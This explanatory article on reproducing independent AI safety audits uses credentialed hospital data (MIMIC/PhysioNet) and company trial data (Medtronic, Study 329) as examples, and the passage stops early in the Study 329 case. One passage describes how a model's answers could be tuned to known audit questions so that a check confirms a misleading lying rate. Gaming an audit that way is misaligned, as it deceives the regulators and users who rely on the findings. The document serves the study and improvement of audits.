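# Credentialed data access and the reproducibility of independent AI safety audits

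## What it takes to check a safety audit a second time

A safety audit of an AI system is an examination, by someone other than its developer, of how the system behaves or how the developer manages its risks. It typically produces findings such as "this model lies in 3% of cases". Regulators, insurers and customers may act on such a figure, but hardly any of them can test it themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The work can be evaluation, which measures some property of a system or company, such as how often a model lies, or verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a 3% figure the company has already published.

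When scientists doubt a number, they usually have someone else check it. This is often hard with AI audits because the evidence may include patient records, company secrets or instructions for causing harm, and whoever holds it decides who may see it and what they may disclose. How much this weakens a finding depends on which evidence is unavailable.

### Reproduction and replication

*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (US National Academies, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of check. Reproduction means getting the same result from the same data, method and code. Replication means getting a consistent answer to the same question from a new study with its own data. Some fields swap the two words. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, adopted the reverse usage in 2016 for the badges it puts on articles.

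Language models complicate the distinction between reproduction and replication a little, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Counting the lies in the first auditor's saved transcripts a second time is a reproduction. Asking the model the same questions again is a replication because it produces new data, and so is asking new ones. To check the 3% claim, a second auditor needs up to five things.

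| What the second auditor needs | In the 3% example | What its absence prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The same system version | The model with its settings, filters and hidden instructions as they stood on the test date | Replication. Reproduction survives if the first auditor saved the answers |
| The test data | The questions and the model's recorded answers | Reproduction. A second team can still replicate with questions of its own |
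| The method and code | The rule for what counts as a lie, and the program that applied it | Reproduction. Replication remains possible, but a different result may only reflect a different rule |
| Time and computing power | Days of access and enough queries for a stable percentage | Mostly replication, since rescoring saved answers usually costs less than fresh runs |
| The right to publish | Permission to report a figure other than 3% | Neither, but nobody outside learns the result |

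The system version is the easiest of these to lose. Developers constantly adjust the model and the software around it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. If one team finds 3% in the May version and a second team finds 6% in the July version, the second result does not refute the first.

The method matters because auditors can define "lie" differently. One may count every false statement, while another counts only those that contradict what the same model says when the question is neutral. Both could report honestly on the same transcripts, and one count could still be several times the other. The National Academies observe that researchers make many such decisions during a study, about which data to select and which settings to use, and that most scientists do not use the tools that would record them.

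Time and computing power limit how many questions a second auditor can ask, and therefore how precisely a replication can check the first result. Suppose the first auditor asked 1,000 questions and counted 30 lies, a rate of 3%. A recount of the saved answers should give exactly 30. If the second team asks 1,000 new questions of the same kind, chance alone would put its rate between about 1.5% and 4.5% about 95% of the time, even if the model had not changed. To narrow that range to between 2.5% and 3.5%, each team needs about 10,000 questions. A second auditor with a week and a small budget may therefore be unable to tell whether a difference of one percentage point is real.

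In *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) says a comprehensive evaluation may require at least documentation, data, code and models, often along with the software that runs the model in its working environment. The right to publish should be on that list too. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who show outsiders non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting work.

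### From public release to on-site audit

The most open way to share sensitive evidence is public release, which lets anyone download the questions, answers and code without asking permission. Credentialed access is open to anyone who meets stated conditions, typically passing an identity check, completing a training course and signing a data use agreement, a contract that sets out how they may use the data and what they may publish.

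A secure research environment adds a technical limit, because approved users analyse the data on a controlled computer system and cannot take it away. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board, gives the example of an education agency that holds pupils' records. Researchers apply with a detailed plan, sign a confidentiality agreement and work remotely. They can download aggregate figures but not individual pupils' records.

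In access by invitation, the data holder or developer picks the outsiders and negotiates terms with each one. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees those contracts. In an on-site audit, the outsiders work on the developer's premises or machines under terms agreed with the developer. One organisation that advised NTIA proposed following the model of the New York Federal Reserve, which embeds a team in every major bank in the city.

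The move to invitation-only access hinders a second check more than any other step on this scale. A researcher in a secure environment may be unable to export any data, but a critic who meets the same conditions can open the same dataset and run the same code. An invited auditor may see far more than either of them, but a critic who doubts that auditor's finding also needs an invitation from the company whose system was audited.

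### What the auditor can see of the model

An auditor may have generous terms and still see little of the model itself. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, borrow a scale from software testing to describe this:

- Black-box access lets the auditor write inputs and read outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities from which the model picks its next word.
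- White-box access opens the whole model: its weights (the numbers that training sets), the activity inside it as it runs, and the ability to fine-tune it, that is, to train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

They also describe "de facto" white-box access, which lets the auditor run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights. This is roughly equivalent to a secure research environment for a dataset. However, definitions of white-box access vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code and the training procedure, so two auditors who both report "white-box access" may have had access to different things.

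That paper argues for black-box access as the minimum in any audit. Such access yields concrete evidence about the specific system and makes it easy to repeat queries. Stronger access would bring an auditor with unlimited resources closer to rebuilding the system from scratch. Black-box access looks sufficient for checking the 3% claim, since the auditor only needs to query the system, record its responses and count them.

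Casper and colleagues give reasons to doubt that. Black-box results depend heavily on which inputs the auditor thinks to try, and the auditor cannot tell whether a low rate of lying comes from the model or from a filter that screens its output. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Reproduction would then confirm the 3% figure, and rerunning the same questions might too. Only new questions or a look inside the model would expose the fault. This is a reason to choose replication over reproduction when an auditor can do only one, and it is why experimenters have begun to measure how findings change with the auditor's level of access.

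The access an auditor needs depends on what they want to know. In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), NTIA suggests that inputs and outputs may be enough to find unlawful discrimination, while estimating the damage thieves could do with a stolen model may require the same access the thieves would have.

### Why holders restrict access

Privacy is the most familiar reason for restricting access to audit data. To test whether a system's loan recommendations are discriminatory, an auditor may need applicants' personal data. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, including model weights and training methods. Other information is dangerous to publish. Developers already withhold details of how they think someone could use a model to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and publishing the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards would help others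 defeat them.

When a company refuses access to its data, outsiders cannot always get it another way. NTIA points out that researchers who collect data without permission, or who bypass a company's technical controls, risk claims for breach of contract or copyright infringement.

How data can be shared depends on why it is restricted. An auditor of a medical AI system seldom needs to know who the patients are, so a hospital can often remove their identities and leave most of the evidence usable. Trade secrets and dangerous details are harder to remove because they may be what the auditor needs to examine. Privacy law has therefore gone furthest in specifying how to share sensitive records.

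### De-identification and data minimisation

In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) governs identifiable health information held by care providers, health plans and the clearinghouses that process their data. Once a hospital has de-identified its records, the rule no longer restricts what the hospital does with them. Guidance from HHS, the US health department, explains the two permitted methods of de-identification.

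Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital deletes 18 types of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. These identifiers include names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, face photographs and fingerprints. The hospital must remove all parts of dates except the year and merge ages of 90 and above into one category. It may keep only the first three digits of a postal code, and only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Under the Expert Determination method, a qualified person applies statistical methods, concludes that the risk of identification is "very small" and documents the analysis.

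HHS says that neither de-identification method brings the risk to zero and that both lose information. This loss can matter to an audit. If each record keeps only the year, an auditor can't tell whether a diagnostic tool's error rate rose after a software update in June. The rule therefore offers an intermediate option, the limited data set, which omits names and other direct identifiers but can keep full dates. Under HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a hospital may share a limited data set only with a recipient who signs a data use agreement and promises not to identify or contact the patients. A hospital may also keep a private code that links each de-identified record to its original, so that the hospital, but not the auditor, can trace a disputed case back to the source.

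The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, sets a general principle of data minimisation, under which personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. For research, the EDPB draft turns this into an order of preference. Researchers should anonymise the data if the research can still be done that way. Otherwise they should pseudonymise the data, which means replacing identities with codes and storing the key separately. They should use directly identifiable records only where strictly necessary.

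Data minimisation can hinder a second check. The first auditor receives only the variables that the first study needed, so a critic who suspects that another variable explains the result will not find it in the file. The EDPB draft leaves a way around this by letting an institution that shares anonymised data keep the identifiable originals for reproducibility or review.

An audit benefits from counting as scientific research because the GDPR relaxes its limits on reusing and storing personal data for research. The draft presumes that a project is research if it meets six conditions, including verifiable results and a team that is free to publish. An auditor whose contract lets the company cut passages from the report might struggle to meet the publishing condition, although the draft accepts some limits to protect trade secrets. The law may also change. White reported in *EU member states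 finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position on GDPR reform that keeps the existing definition of personal data. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position. A month after the member states' agreement, Science Europe, an association of research organisations, asked in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* that the planned legal definition of research cover reproducibility work.

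### Differential privacy

De-identification alters records. Differential privacy leaves them alone and adds calibrated random noise to the statistics that the holder publishes, so that no one person's record changes them much. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record, and a randomised procedure M that turns a dataset into a published result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

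Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) limits what a reader can learn about whether any one person is in the data. At ε = 0 the published result is equally likely with or without that person, so it carries no information about anyone. At ε = 0.1 the probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.11, and at ε = 1 by 2.72. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a neighbour's record was in the dataset could become at most 73% sure after seeing a result at ε = 1. At ε = 5 that limit rises above 99%, which offers little protection.

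Suppose the 3% figure came from private conversations with 1,000 real users, one per user, and 30 of those conversations contained a lie. The standard method for a count adds noise with a typical size of about 1.4 divided by ε. At ε = 1, the noise typically changes the published rate by about 0.14 percentage points, which hardly matters. At ε = 0.1, it changes the rate by about 1.4 points, which makes the finding close to useless. A second auditor who requests the same count gets a slightly different answer. The ε values of successive answers also add up, so if the data holder has set a limit on the total, the first auditor may use all of it and leave none for the second.

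The US Census Bureau and large technology companies already use differential privacy, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Some software vendors may promise that it makes re-identification impossible, but the inequality that defines it does not guarantee that. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives the agency's advice on how to judge such promises.

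### When nobody can repeat the audit

A finding may be correct even if nobody can check it. If a model lied in 30 of 1,000 conversations in March, that count remains true even if nobody can access the transcripts in June. Even a failed replication would not settle whether the finding was correct, since the National Academies point out that such a failure can result from an unknown source of variation as well as from error or fraud. But without the transcripts, readers cannot tell whether the 3% figure came from careful or careless work.

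Readers who cannot check an audit themselves have to rely on what they know about the auditor, including how competent it is, who paid it, who chose it, and whether the company held a redaction right, a contractual power to remove non-public information from the published report. Brundage and colleagues consider this workable because financial auditors and product-testing laboratories also examine confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period before moving between audit work and the industry. More modestly, Casper and colleagues ask auditors to state what access they had and which methods they used.

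An auditor's independence protects against bias but does much less to catch an accidental bug in the scoring code, which a colleague with the transcripts might find in an afternoon. Accounting has a partial solution. In 2002 the US Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, so that someone other than the auditor can check the working papers without opening the client's books to the public. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI.

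## MIMIC and PhysioNet: hospital records open to anyone who qualifies

MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, is a family of databases of patient records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers use it to build and test programs that predict, for example, which intensive-care patients will die. Access is credentialed, so researchers who doubt a published finding can qualify and download the same records the original team used. MIMIC is therefore a good test of how often outsiders can reproduce a result once they have the data.

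PhysioNet, the website that distributes MIMIC, has more than 250,000 registered users from over 180 countries. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs it with money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Merchant's *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard* reports that more than 15,000 publications cited PhysioNet in 2025. Most of PhysioNet's datasets need no credentials, so fewer people are cleared to open MIMIC than are registered.

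### What the records contain

Version 3.1 of MIMIC-IV covers 364,627 people who came to the hospital's emergency department or intensive care units between 2008 and 2022. About 65,000 of them spent time in intensive care (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). The tables hold vital signs, laboratory results, prescriptions, the drugs staff actually gave, and billing codes for diagnoses. Companion datasets add chest X-rays and free-text notes.

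MIMIC-IV's curators removed the identifiers that HIPAA lists and shifted each patient's dates by a random number of days, into the years 2100 to 2200. Each patient's dates move together, so an auditor can still tell that a blood test came four hours after admission, or check whether a model's warnings came early enough to help. But two patients who both appear in 2130 may have arrived a decade apart, and the database gives only a three-year range for when each was actually there. It also omits deaths more than a year after a patient's last discharge, so nobody can use MIMIC-IV to repeat a two-year survival study done on an earlier version.

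The data change between releases too. The curators removed 15,748 patients in version 2.1 and keep their records as an internal test set. They accidentally changed the codes for some laboratory measurements in version 3.0 and restored them in version 3.1. A team that runs another team's program on a different version can therefore get a different answer even if neither made a mistake. PhysioNet prevents silent changes by not letting contributors edit a dataset after publication, but it can block downloads of older versions.

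MIMIC comes from one hospital, so a model that works on its records may fail elsewhere. PhysioNet also distributes eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to 208 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, according to InterHop, an association that promotes open-source software in health care.

### How a researcher gets in

PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* describes two separate checks, which an applicant must pass before signing anything:

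1. Credentialing. The applicant submits information about themselves and their research and names a reference, whom PhysioNet contacts by email. Staff then decide whether the applicant has a legitimate interest in the data. An institutional email address helps them confirm who the applicant is.
2. Training. The applicant takes a free online course on research with human data and uploads the full report of their results. PhysioNet's *CITI Course Instructions* warn that the certificate alone won't do.
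3. Data use agreement. The applicant signs the contract for the dataset.
4. Download. The user copies the files or analyses them on a cloud service.

The agreement forbids users from trying to identify patients or sharing their access with anyone. If users find something that might identify a person, they must report where it is. PhysioNet also limits them to lawful scientific research, so an auditor hired for some other purpose would need to show that the work counts as research. Every team member must qualify separately, including students in a class.

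A critic depends on PhysioNet's staff to process an application, but doesn't need approval from the hospital or the original researchers. In an account based on a 2022 talk, Lyrasis, a non-profit that supports libraries, put the staff's workload at about 350 applications a week. Approval normally takes one to two weeks, but PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) warned in June that staffing changes were likely to cause significant delays.

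Approved users can keep the records on their own computers, which a secure research environment would not allow. But they cannot publish an individual patient's notes or images without that patient's explicit consent, so an auditor who finds that a model misread an X-ray cannot show the X-ray to readers. The auditor can instead deposit a labelled set of such cases on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the original data, so that other approved users can examine each case.

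### Limits by country and on commercial language models

In July 2025 PhysioNet began blocking some users based on where they work or connect from. PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) attributes the change to a US Department of Justice rule on bulk transfers of sensitive personal data. The affected countries include China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. People elsewhere can also lose access if the rule classes them as connected to those countries. The notice applies to "certain controlled-access datasets" but doesn't name them, so researchers cannot tell from it whether MIMIC is included. NIH had introduced a similar ban for its own controlled repositories in April 2025 (*Implementation Update*, 2025).

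These rules change who can act as a second auditor. A determined critic can complete the training and supply references, but most critics cannot change their employer's nationality. According to MIT Jameel Clinic's *PhysioNet at 25*, PhysioNet's team expects further adjustments to its oversight and accepts that some openness may give way to privacy and security.

The data use agreement also forbids sharing records with third parties, and sending a record to a language model on a company's servers gives that company a copy. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) therefore allows an outside service only if it retains none of the data and the user can confirm that the company does not train on the records or let employees read them. PhysioNet warns that even a promise of "zero data retention" may not cover internal logs and temporary copies, and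 says it cannot verify what companies do.

PhysioNet strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own machines. This makes an audit of an openly downloadable model easier to repeat than an audit of a commercial one. The first auditor and anyone who wants to check the result both need suitable terms from the company to test whether a commercial model misreads MIMIC notes.

### Rebuilding the patients of 28 studies

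In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) tested whether access to the records let people reproduce each other's work, looking at studies that used MIMIC to predict deaths. All three had helped build the database, so they knew it better than almost any outside critic would.

They found 28 suitable studies, which reported 38 experiments. The experiments differed in which patients they included, how many hours of data they used and whether they predicted death in hospital or later. For each experiment, the team used the published criteria to extract patients from MIMIC-III and compared the size of the group with the published number. They did not contact the original researchers, because they wanted to know what a reader could do with the publication alone.

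According to the abstract, the rebuilt group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the original in half of the experiments. The detailed tables put the number at 17 of 38, or 45%. That overall rate makes the studies look easier to reproduce than they were, because it includes seven groups that matched exactly without being rebuilt from a description of the patients. Four of these came from a ready-made competition dataset of 4,000 patients, and three were random samples of a fixed size. In the other 31 experiments, the team had to work from a description. Seventeen of those groups differed from the original by more than 25%, and none matched exactly. In the worst case, the original study reported 10,202 patients and the rebuilt group had 21,969.

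Many papers left out details such as the minimum length of stay, or whether a patient who returned to intensive care counted twice. Others were ambiguous: a study of "medical" intensive-care patients might have selected them by the unit they stayed in or by the team that treated them, which does not always give the same group. One of the closest matches, 10,696 patients against a published 10,066, was for a study whose author had described the selection in a doctoral thesis.

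Some omissions changed the medical result. One study reported that about 12% of its patients died within a year of leaving hospital, but the figure for the rebuilt group was nearly 25%. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the original team excluded patients who died before discharge and thought this too obvious to mention. About 12% of the rebuilt group died in hospital, which fits that explanation.

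The team then trained two standard models on each rebuilt group, using a simple set of measurements and no special tuning. Logistic regression adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The comparison used the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk score than a patient who survived. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

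Logistic regression equalled or beat the best published score in 64% of cases, and gradient boosting did so in 82%. These percentages match the results for the 22 experiments on deaths in hospital (14 and 18 of 22). Across all 38 experiments, the tables show that logistic regression equalled or beat the best published score in 27 (71%) and gradient boosting in 32 (84%).

This does not prove that the published models were worse, because the simple models often ran on different patients, and a group with easier cases produces a higher score. Many of the original studies were also about something else and predicted deaths only as a quick check. Still, a reader could not tell from the papers whether a new model had improved on an old one or had been tested on easier cases. In a safety audit, that uncertainty would make a ranking of two products unreliable.

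Automated medical coding, in which a program assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to clinical notes, went through a similar check. In *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, Edin, Junge and colleagues (2023) reran leading models and found that several had performed poorly because of weak settings and badly chosen test data. Earlier papers had also miscalculated a standard score that weights rare and common codes equally, and correcting it roughly doubled the results. The models still struggled with rare codes. The miscalculation had made published models look worse than they were, which suggests carelessness more than exaggeration. Outsiders could find it because they had access to the notes.

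### Code remained scarcer than data

The mortality studies were not unusual. In *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019) compared health research with other branches of machine learning by annotating over 300 papers, more than 100 of them on health.

| Share of papers that | Health | Computer vision | Language processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used public data | 51% | Over 90% | Over 90% |
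| Released their code | 13% | 37% | 50% |
| Tested on several datasets | 19% | 83% | 66% |
| Reported how much results varied | 38% | 17% | 33% |

About half of the health papers used data that others could obtain, counting datasets such as MIMIC as public, but only about one in eight released their code. Health papers were better than those in the other fields at reporting how much their results varied. Their reliance on single datasets is a separate weakness, because a second team can perfectly reproduce a result that holds only in one hospital. McDermott and colleagues also warn that many teams reusing the same few databases can produce models that fit the quirks of those databases.

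A later review, *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2026), covered far more papers but used a cruder method, keyword searches. Its 2,610 papers, published from 2018 to 2024, came from three specialist conferences and from PubMed, an index of medical literature. The review found that 74% of them relied on private data or shared no code. MIMIC was the public dataset mentioned most often. Code sharing had increased at the conferences but had barely changed in PubMed, where fewer than 20% of papers linked to any code. Papers on electronic health records, the kind of data MIMIC holds, shared code least often.

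When the team read 30 of the papers by hand, they found that the search had missed many public datasets, putting the share of papers using public data at 33% when it was 50%. This weakens any claim about how private the field's data are. It matters less for the 74% figure, because a paper without code counts towards it wherever the data come from, and the search estimated code sharing correctly in the sample, at 23%. The share of papers with working code may be lower still, since a link to code does not guarantee that the code runs.

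### Repeating a 2026 audit

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) is an example of a well-documented study that uses credentialed data. It audits two models that predict death in hospital and looks for groups of patients for whom the models perform differently. This matters for safety because a hospital that compares only overall accuracy could choose a model that does badly for one group.

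One model is a logistic regression and the other a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Both learned from 39,046 MIMIC-IV admissions. The audit then compared them on about 50,650 other admissions from MIMIC-IV and eICU, divided into 158 overlapping groups that the study had defined in advance. Each group S received a vulnerability score:

V(S) = 0.25D + 0.25M + 0.5DM

Here D is the difference between the two models' AUROCs in that group, divided by 0.30. M measures how deadly the group's condition is and equals 1 − e^(−3π), where π is the share of its patients who died. If the AUROCs differ by 0.06 and 12% of patients died, D is 0.20, M is about 0.30 and the score is about 0.16.

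Patients with a cardiac diagnosis scored 0.193 (95% confidence interval 0.163 to 0.223). Only this group had both a statistically distinguishable difference and enough patients to support a firm finding. Cardiac patients aged 80 and over scored higher, at 0.307, but there were too few of them to support a firm finding. Adu Bonsu also reports that the logistic regression fell further behind the best overall model than the plan allowed. The result is therefore evidence of disagreement between these two models, and weaker evidence about comparably accurate models in general.

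To reproduce the 0.193, each member of a second team would need to obtain credentials, complete the training and sign the agreements for both databases. The team would then download version 3.1 of MIMIC-IV and version 2.0 of eICU, because other releases may contain different patients or codes. The original author cannot send them the patient records, but he has published the analysis code, the rules for selecting patients and the database queries, so they would not have to reconstruct the groups from written descriptions as Johnson and colleagues did. The queries should return 65,078 admissions from MIMIC-IV and 188,230 from eICU. If the counts differ, the team would know that something went wrong before any model was trained.

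The second team may still lack the complete table for converting the two databases' different race and ethnicity categories into the study's common set. The paper says this table "should be supplied" with the code, but doesn't make clear whether it is there. Without it, the team would have to make its own conversion, and the results could shift because race is one of the models' 15 inputs.

The team could also question the method. The formula gives a group a positive score even when the two models perform equally well, if enough of its patients die. With 30% mortality and no disagreement, the score is about 0.15, not far below the cardiac result. A critic who thinks this is misleading can change the weights, rerun the audit and see whether cardiac patients still stand out. Few outsiders could do that if the audit used a hospital's private records.

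But Adu Bonsu trained the models himself. An outsider who wanted to audit a commercial warning system in the same way would need the vendor's model as well as the patient records, and PhysioNet credentials don't provide access to the model. Even with that access, the auditor would need to know whether the model had been trained on MIMIC, since a model can look unusually accurate on patients whose records were in its training data.

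### Why access was not enough

Credentialing gives a second team the records, but a result also depends on decisions that the records do not contain. Johnson and colleagues had the records of every patient in MIMIC and still could not tell which patients a published study had used. They recommend open code as the simplest remedy, but only 3 of the 28 papers they examined had it. More exact wording would also help. A second team can follow "included patients with at least 1 heart rate observation", but "excluded patients missing data" does not specify which data.

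PhysioNet's current licence requires users to put the code behind their publications in an open repository, but it sets no deadline and describes no procedure for checking compliance. Journals could ask for the code before they publish, when authors still have a strong reason to supply it. Wu and colleagues point to citations as another incentive. In their study, papers with both public data and shared code received on average 110% more citations than papers with neither. This is a correlation, and stronger research groups may simply be more likely to share. Citation counts for papers with and without code also overlapped so much that an individual researcher might not notice any benefit.

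Some of the practical obstacles are getting smaller. In October 2026, PhysioNet added lists of the publications that cite each dataset, which make it easier to find earlier work worth checking. In November, it released a tool that downloads a named version of a dataset and checks every file against its published fingerprint, so two teams can confirm that they have identical records. These additions don't help a second team recover exclusion rules that the first team didn't write down.

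Hardly anyone would have found the failures on MIMIC without credentialed access, so those failures should not count as evidence against it. Wu and colleagues contrast this access with the case of a breast cancer detection model that Google trained on private data. Critics could complain that the Google paper gave too little detail and no code, but they could not rebuild its patient group and count who was missing.

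## Company medical data checked by outsiders: Medtronic, Study 329 and Surgisphere

A company that sells a drug or an implant has much more to lose from an outside check than the hospital that supplies MIMIC, which has little at stake if a critic shows that someone's prediction model is worse than it looked. The company also usually holds the patient records behind its own safety claims. Outsiders who tried to check such claims got very different degrees of access. Medtronic gave a university all its trial data on a disputed product, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) let a team read its records through a remote system, and Surgisphere refused to hand over its database.

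### Medtronic and the bone-growth protein

Spinal fusion treats some back conditions by permanently joining vertebrae, usually with bone taken from the patient's hip. Medtronic's Infuse replaces that bone with rhBMP-2, a manufactured protein that makes new bone grow. In 2011 a review in *The Spine Journal* found that 13 industry-sponsored trials, with 780 patients in total, had reported no complications caused by the protein. *Under-reported complications related to BMP use in spine surgery* (Aspenberg, 2011) contrasts this with US regulatory databases and unsponsored case series, which recorded several problems, including swelling that blocked patients' airways.

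Weeks after the review appeared, Medtronic agreed to give Yale University $2.5 million for two separate reviews of the evidence, according to the Star Tribune's *Medtronic enlists Yale to review bone product* (2011). These became the first project of Yale University Open Data Access (YODA). Medtronic handed over its patient-level trial data, its correspondence with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its reports of adverse events (any harm patients suffered during or after treatment). It also let Yale write the policy for later opening the whole dataset to other researchers, according to a Yale presentation.

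Medtronic paid for the audits, but Yale advertised for research groups and chose two with long experience of combining clinical trials, one at Oregon Health & Science University and one at the University of York. Medtronic told the Star Tribune, in *Did Medtronic sell an unsafe product?*, that it would have no involvement beyond the money, but a Medtronic representative was among the peer reviewers of the draft reports. Commenting on a draft gives a company much less control than the redaction rights that some AI developers hold over outside assessments.

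*Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) describes how Yale kept the teams apart. In December 2011 both teams received the same de-identified records of 2,091 patients from 17 trials, along with the trial protocols and internal summaries. Each team wrote its own plan and deposited it with Yale. The teams did not discuss their methods with each other, and they sent any questions for Medtronic through a coordinator at Yale. Peer reviewers saw only one of the two reports. Both teams published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 18 June 2013.

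### Where Oregon and York differed

The two teams analysed 11 of the same trials. *Safety and effectiveness of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 for spinal fusion*, by the York team of Simmonds, Brown and Heirs (2013), combined patients from all types of fusion surgery. The York team also obtained the records of one trial that Medtronic had not funded. *Effectiveness and harms of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 in spine fusion*, by the Oregon team of Fu, Selph and colleagues, analysed surgery from the front of the body and surgery from the back separately because the risks differ. The Oregon team knew of the trial that Medtronic had not funded but did not ask its investigators for the patient records.

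The table compares their main results as relative risks, so 1.14 means the outcome was 14% more common with rhBMP-2 than without it. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. If an interval includes 1, chance could explain the difference.

| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion at 24 months | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) | Front: 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24). Back: 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) |
| Disability and back pain | Less with rhBMP-2 | Front: less with rhBMP-2. Back: no clear difference |
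| Leg pain | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Cancer at 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer up to 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

On fusion, York reported a benefit and Oregon did not, but their estimates are close. Oregon's figure for surgery from the back is slightly higher than York's overall figure, but it comes from 637 patients, compared with York's 1,078, so its interval is wider and includes 1. By splitting the patients, Oregon lost statistical power but produced results that a surgeon planning a particular operation could use.

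The cancer results matter more for safety. At 48 months the teams had similar results. Both found cancer almost twice as common with rhBMP-2, but chance could explain the difference. Only Oregon reported the 24-month figure, which chance does not easily explain, so someone who read only York's review would not have known about it. Oregon urged caution because few patients developed cancer and the cancers were of different kinds.

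The York team concluded that rhBMP-2 improved fusion but reduced pain too little to matter to patients, and that its cancer risk was uncertain. They advised surgeons to explain this to patients and let them choose. The Oregon team concluded that rhBMP-2 had no proven clinical advantage over a bone graft and that it was hard to say when anyone should use it. Low and colleagues, who included members of both teams, disagreed among themselves about how much these differences mattered.

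The two teams' findings differed much more from the published trials than from each other, at least on harm. The University of York's *Adverse events under-reported* (2013) estimates that only about 18.5% of the adverse events in the patient-level data from randomised trials had reached the published literature. For the licensed form of the product, the figure was 10.5%. The missing data made little difference to estimates of how well the protein worked. Fu and colleagues were harsher about the early journal articles, which they found had misrepresented both benefits and harms through selective reporting, duplicate publication and underreporting.

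### What a second team adds to one dataset

Readers of a single audit cannot see how much its estimate depends on the auditor's choices. If a second team studies new patients and gets a different answer, the difference could come from the patients or from the auditors' choices. Oregon and York analyzed almost the same patients, so their disagreements came mostly from how they grouped patients, which time points they reported and how they judged small effects.

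This was a replication on shared data, since each team designed its own method. A reproduction, with Oregon rerunning York's code, would have caught programming errors but probably not produced the 24-month cancer figure. The design also made it harder for either team to slant its findings, because each knew the other was about to publish from the same records.

Comparing two teams can show that analysts' choices affect the results, but it gives only a rough idea of how much. Yale set the same research aims for both, and both specialised in this kind of review. A third team with different habits might have differed more from either. The two teams' agreement also isn't evidence that the trial records were sound. Fu and colleagues note that the people who assessed outcomes in the trials knew which treatment patients had received, that the trials recorded harms poorly, and that none was truly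 independent of industry. Neither Oregon nor York could count a complication that a trial investigator never recorded.

The two review teams also could not analyse evidence that Medtronic had mislaid. Becker's Spine Review reported that the company later acknowledged stopping a review of past Infuse patients' charts without properly archiving it or reporting it to the FDA. Medtronic identified that material in 2013, and Low and colleagues do not list it among the data that Yale passed on in 2011. Medtronic disputed the *Star Tribune*'s account of the episode, including what the newspaper wrote about adverse event data in the Yale reviews. Another team with the same files could not have found the contents of the chart review, because that would have required searching Medtronic's own archives.

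After the two reviews appeared, Yale opened the dataset to other researchers. Harlan Krumholz, who led the project, told the Yale Alumni Magazine that anyone who distrusted findings paid for by Medtronic could check the data themselves. Only four teams applied. Yale approved all four, and two published. No requests came after January 2014, and Medtronic withdrew the data in the summer of 2015. The two teams that published kept their access for five years in case someone questioned their work, but a new critic in 2016 could not get the data.

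### Study 329 through a remote desktop

Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, in 275 adolescents with major depression. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GSK, ran the trial at 12 North American centres from 1994. Patients took paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo for eight weeks. A 2001 article in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry*, with the psychiatrist Martin Keller as first author, concluded that paroxetine was effective and generally well tolerated.

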